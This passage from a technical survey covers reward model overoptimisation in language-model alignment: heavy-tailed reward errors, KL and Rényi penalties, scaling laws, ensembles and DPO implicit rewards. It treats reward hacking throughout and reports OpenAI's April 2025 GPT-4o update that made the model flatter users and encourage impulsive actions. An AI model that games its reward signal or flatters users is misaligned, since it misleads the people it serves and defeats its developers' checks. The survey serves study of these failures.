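Methods differ in how exposed they are to reward errors. According to Huang, Zhan and colleagues, methods that use the reward model's scores without adjustment need data that cover every policy they might choose. Pessimistic methods, which lower the scores of responses that the data cover poorly, need good coverage only of the policy they are meant to match. The KL penalty is too weak to provide this protection, and their alternative, chi-squared regularisation, in effect penalises the coverage coefficient C.

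### Heavy-tailed errors

The errors so far have been modest, with a rare response overrated by a few points. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine what happens when the proxy can overrate a response by any amount. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The answer depends on the distribution's tail, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Power laws such as 1/t³ are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

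Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. One such policy raises the total probability of responses scoring above a very high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses add at least c to the average proxy reward. The divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the reference probability of a score above t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

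If P(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10, then with t = 1,000 the policy gives an extreme response 1% of the time, at a divergence of about 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 responses, at a divergence of about 0.0003. The average proxy reward rises by at least about 10 in both cases. With a light tail such as P(t) = e^(−t), the same changes would each require a divergence of about 10.

If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference has almost the same average true reward as the reference, even though its proxy reward is far higher. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, since the true reward doesn't improve but need not fall.

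With heavy tails, the tilted target doesn't exist, because the sum Z in its formula is infinite at every β. The KL divergence fails here because it is an average over the policy's responses, and extreme responses are too rare to affect it much. They do affect the coverage coefficient, which is about 100,000 for the policy with t = 1,000 and 100 million for the one with t = 1,000,000.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training with a KL penalty would increase both the reward and the divergence, which might still improve the true reward. They also found little evidence of heavy tails in the two reward models they examined, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched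 for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. They could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so extreme errors may remain undiscovered.

Their result for light tails is more encouraging, but it requires the error to be independent of the true reward. In that case, exp(r̂/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error. The true reward is then tilted as it would be by a perfect reward model, and the errors only add divergence. As β approaches zero, the average true reward grows without limit if the true reward itself has no upper limit.

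It is a strong assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of the true reward. The assumption fails in the running example, where the only error is on the worst response. Kwa and colleagues give a subtler case, in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution and the errors average zero at every level of quality. Responses within one standard deviation of the mean have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest have none. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, and the average true reward among them tends to zero, the average for all responses. Unbiased errors are therefore not enough for safety, even when they are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect this kind of dependence explains why experiments find overoptimisation with reward models that appear light-tailed.

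### How later work extended the result

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that error is independent of true reward, and find that optimisation can lower the true reward when errors are heavy-tailed. In their example, the true reward is never below zero and averages 1, and the largest errors fall mostly on the worst responses. Among responses with a proxy score above m, the average true reward falls roughly as 1/m² for one choice of tail, so it is about 0.01 at m = 10. A lighter tail unexpectedly makes it fall faster, because of how the example links error to quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had already found that the proxy and the true goal can be negatively correlated among top scores when the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal. Both papers model optimisation as keeping only responses above a threshold, with no KL penalty, so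 their results describe extreme selection rather than a particular training run.

A more direct answer to Kwa and colleagues is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α:

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ π₀(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y))^α.

As α approaches 1, D_α becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. Higher orders put more weight on responses whose probability has risen many times over, which are the responses the c/t construction exploits. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that for any α above 1, a limit on D_α also limits how far the average proxy reward can rise above the reference policy's. Their theorem covers many heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws. For a power law with finite variance,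 the Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives a similar limit when α = 2. Both results rule out unlimited inflation of the proxy, but they don't rule out a fall in the true reward.

They tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on a small reward model, using a larger reward model to stand in for the true reward. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so ranking accuracy stays the same. The larger model's score rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

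The comparison probably favours the Rényi penalties. Every run used a penalty coefficient of 1, but the Rényi divergence of a given policy never decreases as α increases, so higher orders also impose a stronger penalty overall. A KL penalty with a larger coefficient might have prevented some of the collapse.

### A deployed case: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began a full rollback on 28 April. It explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

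OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Several of these changes had looked beneficial when tested separately. In an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

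This fits the three premises well. Users overrate some agreeable responses, and training made highly rated responses more common, so agreeable responses of poor quality became more common too. The change was mostly in what the training rewarded. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the company weakened the KL penalty or trained for longer. A new reward signal can shift the policy towards overrated responses even if the amount of optimisation stays the same.

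The problem also got through OpenAI's pre-launch checks. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. Those tests relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they probably shared the bias of the new reward signal. A test with the same errors as the reward can't reveal the gap between proxy and true reward. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. It launched the model because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong.

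OpenAI presented this as an early assessment, and neither post includes reward curves or results from training without the new signal. The case is good evidence that a flawed reward signal can worsen a deployed model while the usual metrics look good, but we can't tell from it how much of the damage came from that signal rather than the other changes, such as those to memory.

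## How far a given reward model can be optimised

In the running example, the true reward peaked near β = 0.78 and then fell. That peak is easy to find because the example fixes the true rewards in advance. With a real reward model, finding the peak would take fresh human judgements at every stage of training, so most measurements of overoptimisation come from simulations.

### The simulated set-up

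Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design that later work still follows. A large "gold" reward model stands in for the true reward. It scores pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair is labelled as preferred. Smaller reward models learn from these labels as they would from human ones. The researchers then optimise against one of the small models and score the results with the gold model, which is far cheaper than asking people.

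The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. For the main results, each proxy learned from 90,000 comparisons.

The simulation leaves out any difference between the labels and what people actually want. In the GPT-4o case, users' ratings probably favoured agreeable answers. In a simulation, that bias would be part of the gold model and would count as true quality. The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", from the experiments, is a small example of the problem. With best-of-10 selection, the answer is "A sponge", which the gold model scores at 0.48. With best-of-1,000, it is a description of a tornado, which the proxy scores highly and the gold model scores at −0.34. With best-of-30,000, it is a description of a pothole, which the gold model, the stand-in for the true reward, scores at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

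The gold model and the proxies are also more alike than a reward model and a person would be, since all of them are GPT-3 models with an added scoring layer. Gao and colleagues give this similarity as one reason their results might not transfer to human feedback. If the gold model and a proxy make the same errors, the measured damage is smaller than the real damage.

### The 2022 curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain follows one formula for best-of-N selection and another for reinforcement learning with PPO. Both formulas have two fitted constants, a and b, whose values differ between the methods. Each curve peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero.

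| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d · (a − b·d) | d · (a − b·log d) |
| Peak | d = a/(2b) | d = e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain back to zero | d = a/b | d = e^(a/b) |

Best-of-N therefore loses all its gains at four times the KL divergence where it peaks, and reinforcement learning loses its gains at about 7.4 times. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

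The evidence for the best-of-N formula is unusually good because the formula predicted new results well. The researchers chose it using data up to N = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000. The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is log N − (N − 1)/N, so this raised the maximum divergence from 5.9 to 10. The researchers also checked the reinforcement-learning formula by extrapolation, but they had already seen the later data when they chose that formula.

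Larger reward models could withstand more optimisation. Both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and b fell as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning, however, one value of a fitted every size, so the whole benefit of a larger reward model came from a smaller b. Because b appears in an exponent, a small reduction in it has a large effect. If a/b rises from 2 to 2.5 because b shrinks, the peak moves from a divergence of 7.4 to one of 20, and the gain at the peak grows by about a third.

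Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

More data helped too, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, but training on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

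Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This explanation is their expectation, and they did not test it separately. Independent, normally distributed noise would not cause a fall, because by the formula from Majka and El-Mhamdi it would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score.

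### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of various strengths, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had diverged from its start. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping the run early. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

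They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact standard for this comparison. If q is the tilted target for a reward, the gain in that reward is

E_q[r] − E_π₀[r] = β · [KL(q‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖q)].

For the true reward at β = 1 in the running example, the two divergences are 0.051 and 0.066. Their sum, 0.117, equals the rise in expected reward from 0.799 to 0.916. No policy at the same divergence from the reference can gain more. In experiments on safety and summarisation, best-of-N came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. Reinforcement learning evidently changes the policy in some ways that don't raise the reward. The same KL divergence therefore corresponds to different reward gains under the two approaches,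 and a safe KL budget found for one can't simply be reused for the other.

The 2022 law also makes a prediction about collecting new labels during training. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and fit a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same and distances add up, each stage gains (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is

d · (a − b·log d + b·log k).

Using k stages adds b·d·log k to the gain. At the distance where a single reward model's gain peaks at b·d, four stages would gain 2.4 times as much. That seems too high, because the formula already fails at small distances, and short stages rely on it there. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction, and they expect it to break down below some minimum distance.

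### A law for data and divergence together

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing rule for data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

More optimisation helps while the KL budget, K, is smaller than log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that point only more data helps, so K should grow with log M.

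Their theory treats alignment as a selection problem. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation s. A given prompt makes each response a candidate answer with probability p. This p measures the overlap between prompts, and p = 1 means that every comparison is useful for every prompt. The reference policy has no information about the rewards. Any policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within the budget then satisfies

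gain ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof handles K and M separately. For K, it uses a standard inequality for KL divergence. For any positive t,

t · gain ≤ K + log E_π₀[exp(t · (r − mean reward))].

If rewards are normally distributed, the last term is at most t²s²/2, so the gain is at most K/t + ts²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K). The early part of Gao's curves has the same form, with the gain rising roughly in proportion to d.

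The proof derives the dependence on M by counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM are candidates for a given prompt. The data contain no information about the other candidates, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, a policy could pick the best candidate in the data. The expected maximum of that many normal variables is at most s√(2·log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

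A simple procedure comes close to this bound. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses (774 responses for 300,000 comparisons) to get their full ranking. The policy then draws about e^K of these responses at random and returns the highest-ranked one. For large K and M, the gain is about s√(2 · min(K, log(p√(2M)))). Since log √M is half of log M, this falls short of the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2. The same upper bound holds when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the procedure then needs more comparisons to average out the noise.

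The achievable gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. With p = 1 and constants ignored, it scales as √log M, which is 2.83 for 3,000 comparisons and 3.55 for 300,000. A hundred times as many labels therefore raises the gain by only about a quarter. Achieving this also requires increasing the KL budget from 8.0 to 12.6. In best-of-N selection, that would mean sampling about 800,000 responses per prompt instead of 8,000.

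### How well the law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from public chatbot conversations and made 300 pairs of responses for each. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts in a fixed order. For evaluation, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They optimised by best-of-N selection and by reweighting these responses according to the tilted target. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score reached at any level of optimisation.

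They then fitted several curves to these peaks. R² is the share of the variation a curve accounts for. In the runs with noisy labels, about a third of the 300,000 labels differed from the gold model's ranking.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | R² for √log M | R² for log M | R² for √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
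| 0.6B | noisy | reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 1.7B | noisy | reweighting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 |
| 4B | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 97% to 99% for the fit, but this holds only for exact labels. With noisy labels, which are closer to human feedback, the range is 94.7% to 96.3%, and log M fits about as well as √log M.

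The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish √log M from log M much less well. A paired test favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with exact labels and found no difference for the smallest. The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range because, if both pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise.

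The theory also gives no reason to expect such a good fit. In the theory, a response that nobody has compared offers no gain, but every test prompt in the experiment was new, so all the gain came from what the reward model had generalised from other prompts. Aouad and colleagues intend p to represent this generalisation, but they don't measure it. The value p = 1 and the missing constants can't be taken literally either. If they could, the limit of 8,192 samples would have stopped the gain from growing after about 3,000 comparisons, but it kept rising up to 300,000.

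The law is best read as a good description of diminishing returns from preference data. The evidence for it comes from one family of proxies and one gold model. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

### A proxy that levels off instead of declining

The law describes the height of the peak but not the decline after it. A step in the proof shows when there would be no decline.

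The proxy in that proof is the posterior mean, the expected true reward of a response given all the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues show that for any policy that knows only the comparisons and the prompt,

average true reward = average proxy reward.

Given the data, the policy's choice of response is independent of the true rewards, so the expected true reward of whatever it picks equals the proxy score. Increasing K leaves all the old policies allowed, so the best achievable proxy reward can't fall, and neither can the expected true reward, which equals it. A developer may reach a point where optimising such a proxy further brings no gain, but can't overoptimise it.

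Under these assumptions, a declining true reward shows that the proxy isn't the posterior mean. The proxy is miscalibrated, because the responses it scores highest are worth less than their scores. Calibration here applies to the reward itself, which is a stricter requirement than calibrated win probabilities.

In the running example, annotators have almost never compared D with anything. A posterior mean would keep D's score near the average for unfamiliar responses, perhaps at 0, even though its true reward is −1. With heavier optimisation, the policy would then converge to an even split between A and B, with a true reward of 1, so the error in D's score would do no harm.

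This doesn't conflict with Kwa and colleagues' finding that unbiased errors can still ruin the outcome. In their example, the errors average zero among responses of the same true quality. When the score is a posterior mean, the errors average zero among responses with the same score, and optimisation selects by score.

Real reward models have no such guarantee. Maximum-likelihood fitting does not automatically pull the score of an unfamiliar response back towards the average. The result also depends on having the right prior beliefs about rewards and a reference policy that carries no information about those rewards. It holds on average over possible datasets, so one misleading dataset can still produce a decline.

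### The same curve without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in DPO-type methods. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They ran each method at seven values of β. As a stand-in for the true reward, they used GPT-4's comparisons of the models' summaries with human-written ones.

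As KL divergence increased, the model's win rate rose and then fell. With weak KL penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest models deteriorated almost immediately. Models trained with IPO declined less, and the largest of them showed little or no decline.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially Gao's formula for best-of-N, fits about equally well. The data therefore confirm that the curves rise and then fall, but don't establish which formula they follow. The cause of this pattern may also differ from that in reinforcement learning, since DPO only weakly constrains the policy's probabilities for responses outside the data.

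### Do ensembles of reward models remove the peak?

If reward models make different mistakes, developers can train several and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining them: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and taking the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models' scores.

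Suppose five reward models all give A a score of 1, and give D scores of 9, 1, 0, −1 and −2. D's mean score is 1.4, so one bad model puts D ahead of A when the scores are averaged. Two more cautious rules rank A above D. Taking the lowest score gives D −2, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives it −6.3, while A scores 1 under both.

Coste and colleagues used a simulation like Gao's, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate human disagreement. Their five reward models shared the same data and differed only in random seed. With best-of-N, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation up to N = 12,500, but the mean did when labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced but did not eliminate overoptimisation. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it for the length of the run. A single reward model with noisy labels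 needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final score.

These results show a benefit, but only within the range tested. They also come from a setting where much of the error was random noise that differed from model to model.

Cautious rules don't help with an error that every ensemble member shares. If the five scores for D were 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, D would beat A under all three rules, and the small variance would make the score look reliable. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members came from separate pre-training runs. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member made similar mistakes.

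In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned from language models' judgements of its solutions, without access to the correct answers. Using several evaluators instead of one made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, still rose at first and then declined while the ensemble's reward kept climbing. Because these problems have known answers, the decline could be measured directly, without relying on a gold model.

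Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how correlation limits an ensemble. If J reward models have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has the same variance as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

independent models. For five models with a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.7. However many models one adds, it never reaches 2.

Best-of-N selection can overstate the quality of the response it picks. For errors with normal-like tails, the overstatement is at most √(2v·log N), apart from any constant offset, where v is roughly the variance of the reward error. One reward model at N = 1,000 has the same bound as the five-model ensemble at N = 100,000 or an unlimited ensemble at N = 1,000,000. By this measure, the ensemble allows much more optimisation, but the error still grows with N. The bound covers only the gap between score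 and quality, so it doesn't predict when quality starts to fall.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. They prove that the result of training on the mean of n reward models approaches the ideal at a rate of 1/√n as n grows. This requires the models' errors to cancel out on average, which is unlikely when they share training data and base models. Overall, the evidence suggests that ensembles delay overoptimisation, and delay it longer when their members are less alike.

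*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes using a single distributional reward model, which predicts a distribution of possible rewards, instead of choosing between combination rules. An effective score can then be derived from that distribution, for instance by assuming rewards somewhat worse than predicted. If the uncertainty is normally distributed and a KL penalty limits how much worse the assumed rewards can be, the score is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, as in the third rule of Coste and colleagues. By the posterior-mean result, this deduction would be unnecessary if the predicted distribution were correct. It is meant to protect against an incorrect distribution, but it fails if the model is confidently wrong about D.

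Developers can't use disagreement among reward models to detect errors the models share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Only an outside measure of quality can separate true quality from shared error. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because its own random errors look exactly like errors shared by the whole ensemble. Two outside measures with independent errors solve that problem, and the best candidates work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a separate language model.

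## Direct preference optimisation: the policy as its own reward model

DPO has no separate reward model that developers could average, audit or retrain. It computes reward scores from the policy's own probabilities, so an error in the scores is also an error in the policy.

### From the tilted target to a loss on comparisons

The tilted target is q(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

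r(y) = β · log(q(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two rewards are subtracted. DPO replaces q with the policy π that is being trained, and defines the implicit reward as

r̂(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability that y beats y′ as σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)), and training minimises the average of

−log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)).

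DPO uses the ordinary reward-model loss, but it computes a response's score from how much more likely the policy has become to produce that response since training began. An explicit reward model computes the score with an added output layer.

In the running example, the tilted target for the true reward at β = 1 has implicit rewards of 0.135 for A and B, −0.865 for C and −1.865 for D. These equal the true rewards of 1, 1, 0 and −1 minus log Z, which is 0.865, so the differences in reward between responses are all correct.

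Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by β · σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)). Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect. The coefficient β sets how far probabilities must move to express a given preference. To predict that A beats C 73% of the time, the policy must multiply A's odds against C by 2.7 at β = 1, but by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

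Given unlimited comparisons of every response and a policy that can represent any distribution, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy equals the tilted target for the reward that best explains the annotators' choices. Two-stage training, which fits a reward model and then optimises a policy against it, would reach the same policy if both stages worked perfectly. DPO therefore inherits any bias in the labels. If annotators consistently judged D to be two points better than A, DPO at β = 0.25 would learn to answer D 79% of the time, as would a policy perfectly optimised against the proxy.

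### What the loss leaves open

Real datasets compare only a few responses to each prompt. Suppose a dataset compares only A with C and B with C, and C always loses. The loss falls as the policy makes C less likely relative to A and B, but it hardly depends on which other responses receive the probability taken from C.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | DPO loss, β = 1 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
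| Reference | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.199 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| C's share goes to A and B | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 |
| C's share goes to D | 0.400 | 0.400 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.200 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.60 |
| Most probability goes to D | 0.050 | 0.050 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.900 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | −0.80 |

The last policy has the lowest loss and by far the worst true reward. The probabilities of A and B have fallen to an eighth of their reference values, but C's has fallen by a factor of about 200 million, so the ratios in the loss still strongly favour A and B over C.

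Unanimous labels drive C's probability to zero, but D's probability would be unconstrained even with realistic labels. If C beat A 27% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the loss would fix the ratio of A to B to C at 0.458 : 0.458 : 0.084. The loss would be equally low whether D had 0.1% of the total probability or 90%.

These comparisons would give an explicit reward model no information about D either. But policy-gradient training with that model applies the KL penalty to the policy's own responses, so at β = 1 D would need a score six points above A's to become as common as A. DPO, like methods that minimise KL(q‖π), averages over a fixed dataset, and the penalty enters only through the log-ratios of responses in that dataset. The DPO loss has no term for the policy's KL divergence from the reference, which is 5.9 for the last policy in the table.

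*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. The proof assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability separately. A policy minimises the DPO loss if it drives the probability of every rejected response to zero and gives every chosen response some probability above zero, however small. (In the running example, C appears in more than one pair, but the result is the same because C is never the chosen response.) The implicit reward gap between chosen and rejected responses grows without limit. Changing β affects how quickly training approaches this solution but not the solution itself.

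Fisch and colleagues argue that these assumptions are more realistic than they look, since datasets often have one label per pair and policies have billions of parameters. Still, a real policy can't adjust the probability of each response separately, and developers stop training long before the loss reaches zero. The theorem shows which policies the loss permits, but the model and optimiser determine which of those policies training moves towards.

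They study that question in a very simple language model, which draws each word independently. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "sky", "is", "blue" and "green", all equally likely at first. The chosen response is "the sky is blue" and the rejected one is "the sky is green". They differ only in the last word, so DPO can widen the gap only by raising the score of "blue" and lowering that of "green". The probability of the chosen sentence at first rises from 0.0016 to about 0.0022. But if training continues until the score of "blue" has risen by 4 and that of "green" has fallen by 4, the probability of the chosen sentence is only 0.000005, while that of "blue blue blue blue" is 0.81. The loss is still almost zero, because the rejected sentence is even less likely than the chosen one.

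Fisch and colleagues prove that probability moves in this way towards the words that most distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one, and that the chosen response's probability falls most when the two are similar. Real language models take word order into account, so they needn't fail this badly. But in several experiments that Fisch and colleagues cite, the probability of preferred responses also fell. This isn't always harmful. The policy would be no worse if A's probability moved to the equally good B, but the DPO loss would be the same if that probability moved to D instead.

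### How accurate are implicit rewards?

Every DPO-trained policy is also an implicit reward model, so researchers can measure how accurately it ranks responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) tests explicit and implicit reward models trained on the same comparisons from the same starting language models, of 2 and 7 billion parameters. On new comparisons from the training distribution, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit model was ahead more than 90% of the time. Across five settings with shifted prompts, responses or both, the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

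These gaps are small, but they affected the policies in a further experiment. Lin and colleagues repeatedly sampled new responses from a 2-billion-parameter policy, labelled them with one of the two reward models, and trained the policy on them by DPO. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, was 10.1% after the initial DPO training. After two rounds of further training, it was 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one. The experiment used only one small model, but most of the benefit of its further rounds depended on having a separate reward model.

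In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues reported that most of the preference-tuned models they tested had ranking accuracies below 60%. But they counted a pair as correct when the policy gave the preferred response the higher probability, without dividing by the reference probability. A policy can fail that test and still have perfect implicit rewards. For example, the proxy scores D three points higher than C, but in the tilted target for the proxy at β = 1, D has a probability of only 0.8% and C has 8.3%, because D was much rarer under the reference policy. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence about implicit-reward accuracy.

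In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward model on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested changes of wording separately from changes of subject. For models trained on chat data, they changed the wording by paraphrasing and translating the test responses. For models trained on mathematics, they used a second mathematics benchmark as the change of wording.

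| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models were much worse when the wording changed, but they were better at mathematics and code after training on chat. This only partly agrees with Lin and colleagues, who found no difference on familiar data and a consistent disadvantage on unfamiliar data. The two studies used different models and training settings, and most of Lin and colleagues' unfamiliar data was still chat or summarisation, so it may have differed more in wording than in subject.

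Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to how a language model computes probabilities. Suppose a user asks the model whether it agrees with a statement, and the chosen answer is "Yes" and the rejected one "No". The model gives every word a raw score and converts these scores into probabilities. The implicit reward gap between the two answers depends only on their raw scores, so if developers train only the final layer, an update changes only those two scores. The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" then change by the same factor, so the reward gap between them stays at zero and the implicit reward model does no better than chance at ranking them. An explicit reward model scores an internal representation of the whole text, where "Yes" and "Sure" probably lie close together, so training on one can also improve the scoring of the other.

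The proof covers only one-word responses and frozen internal representations, but the effect also appeared when Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters. They wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. The explicit models also ranked paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit ones were right only 2% of the time. This is far worse than chance, so making agreement more likely in one wording had made it relatively less likely in others.

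Implicit reward models can evidently learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward models recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit ones, yet never produced one. This is evidence against the earlier suggestion that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them.

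### Is two-stage training better?

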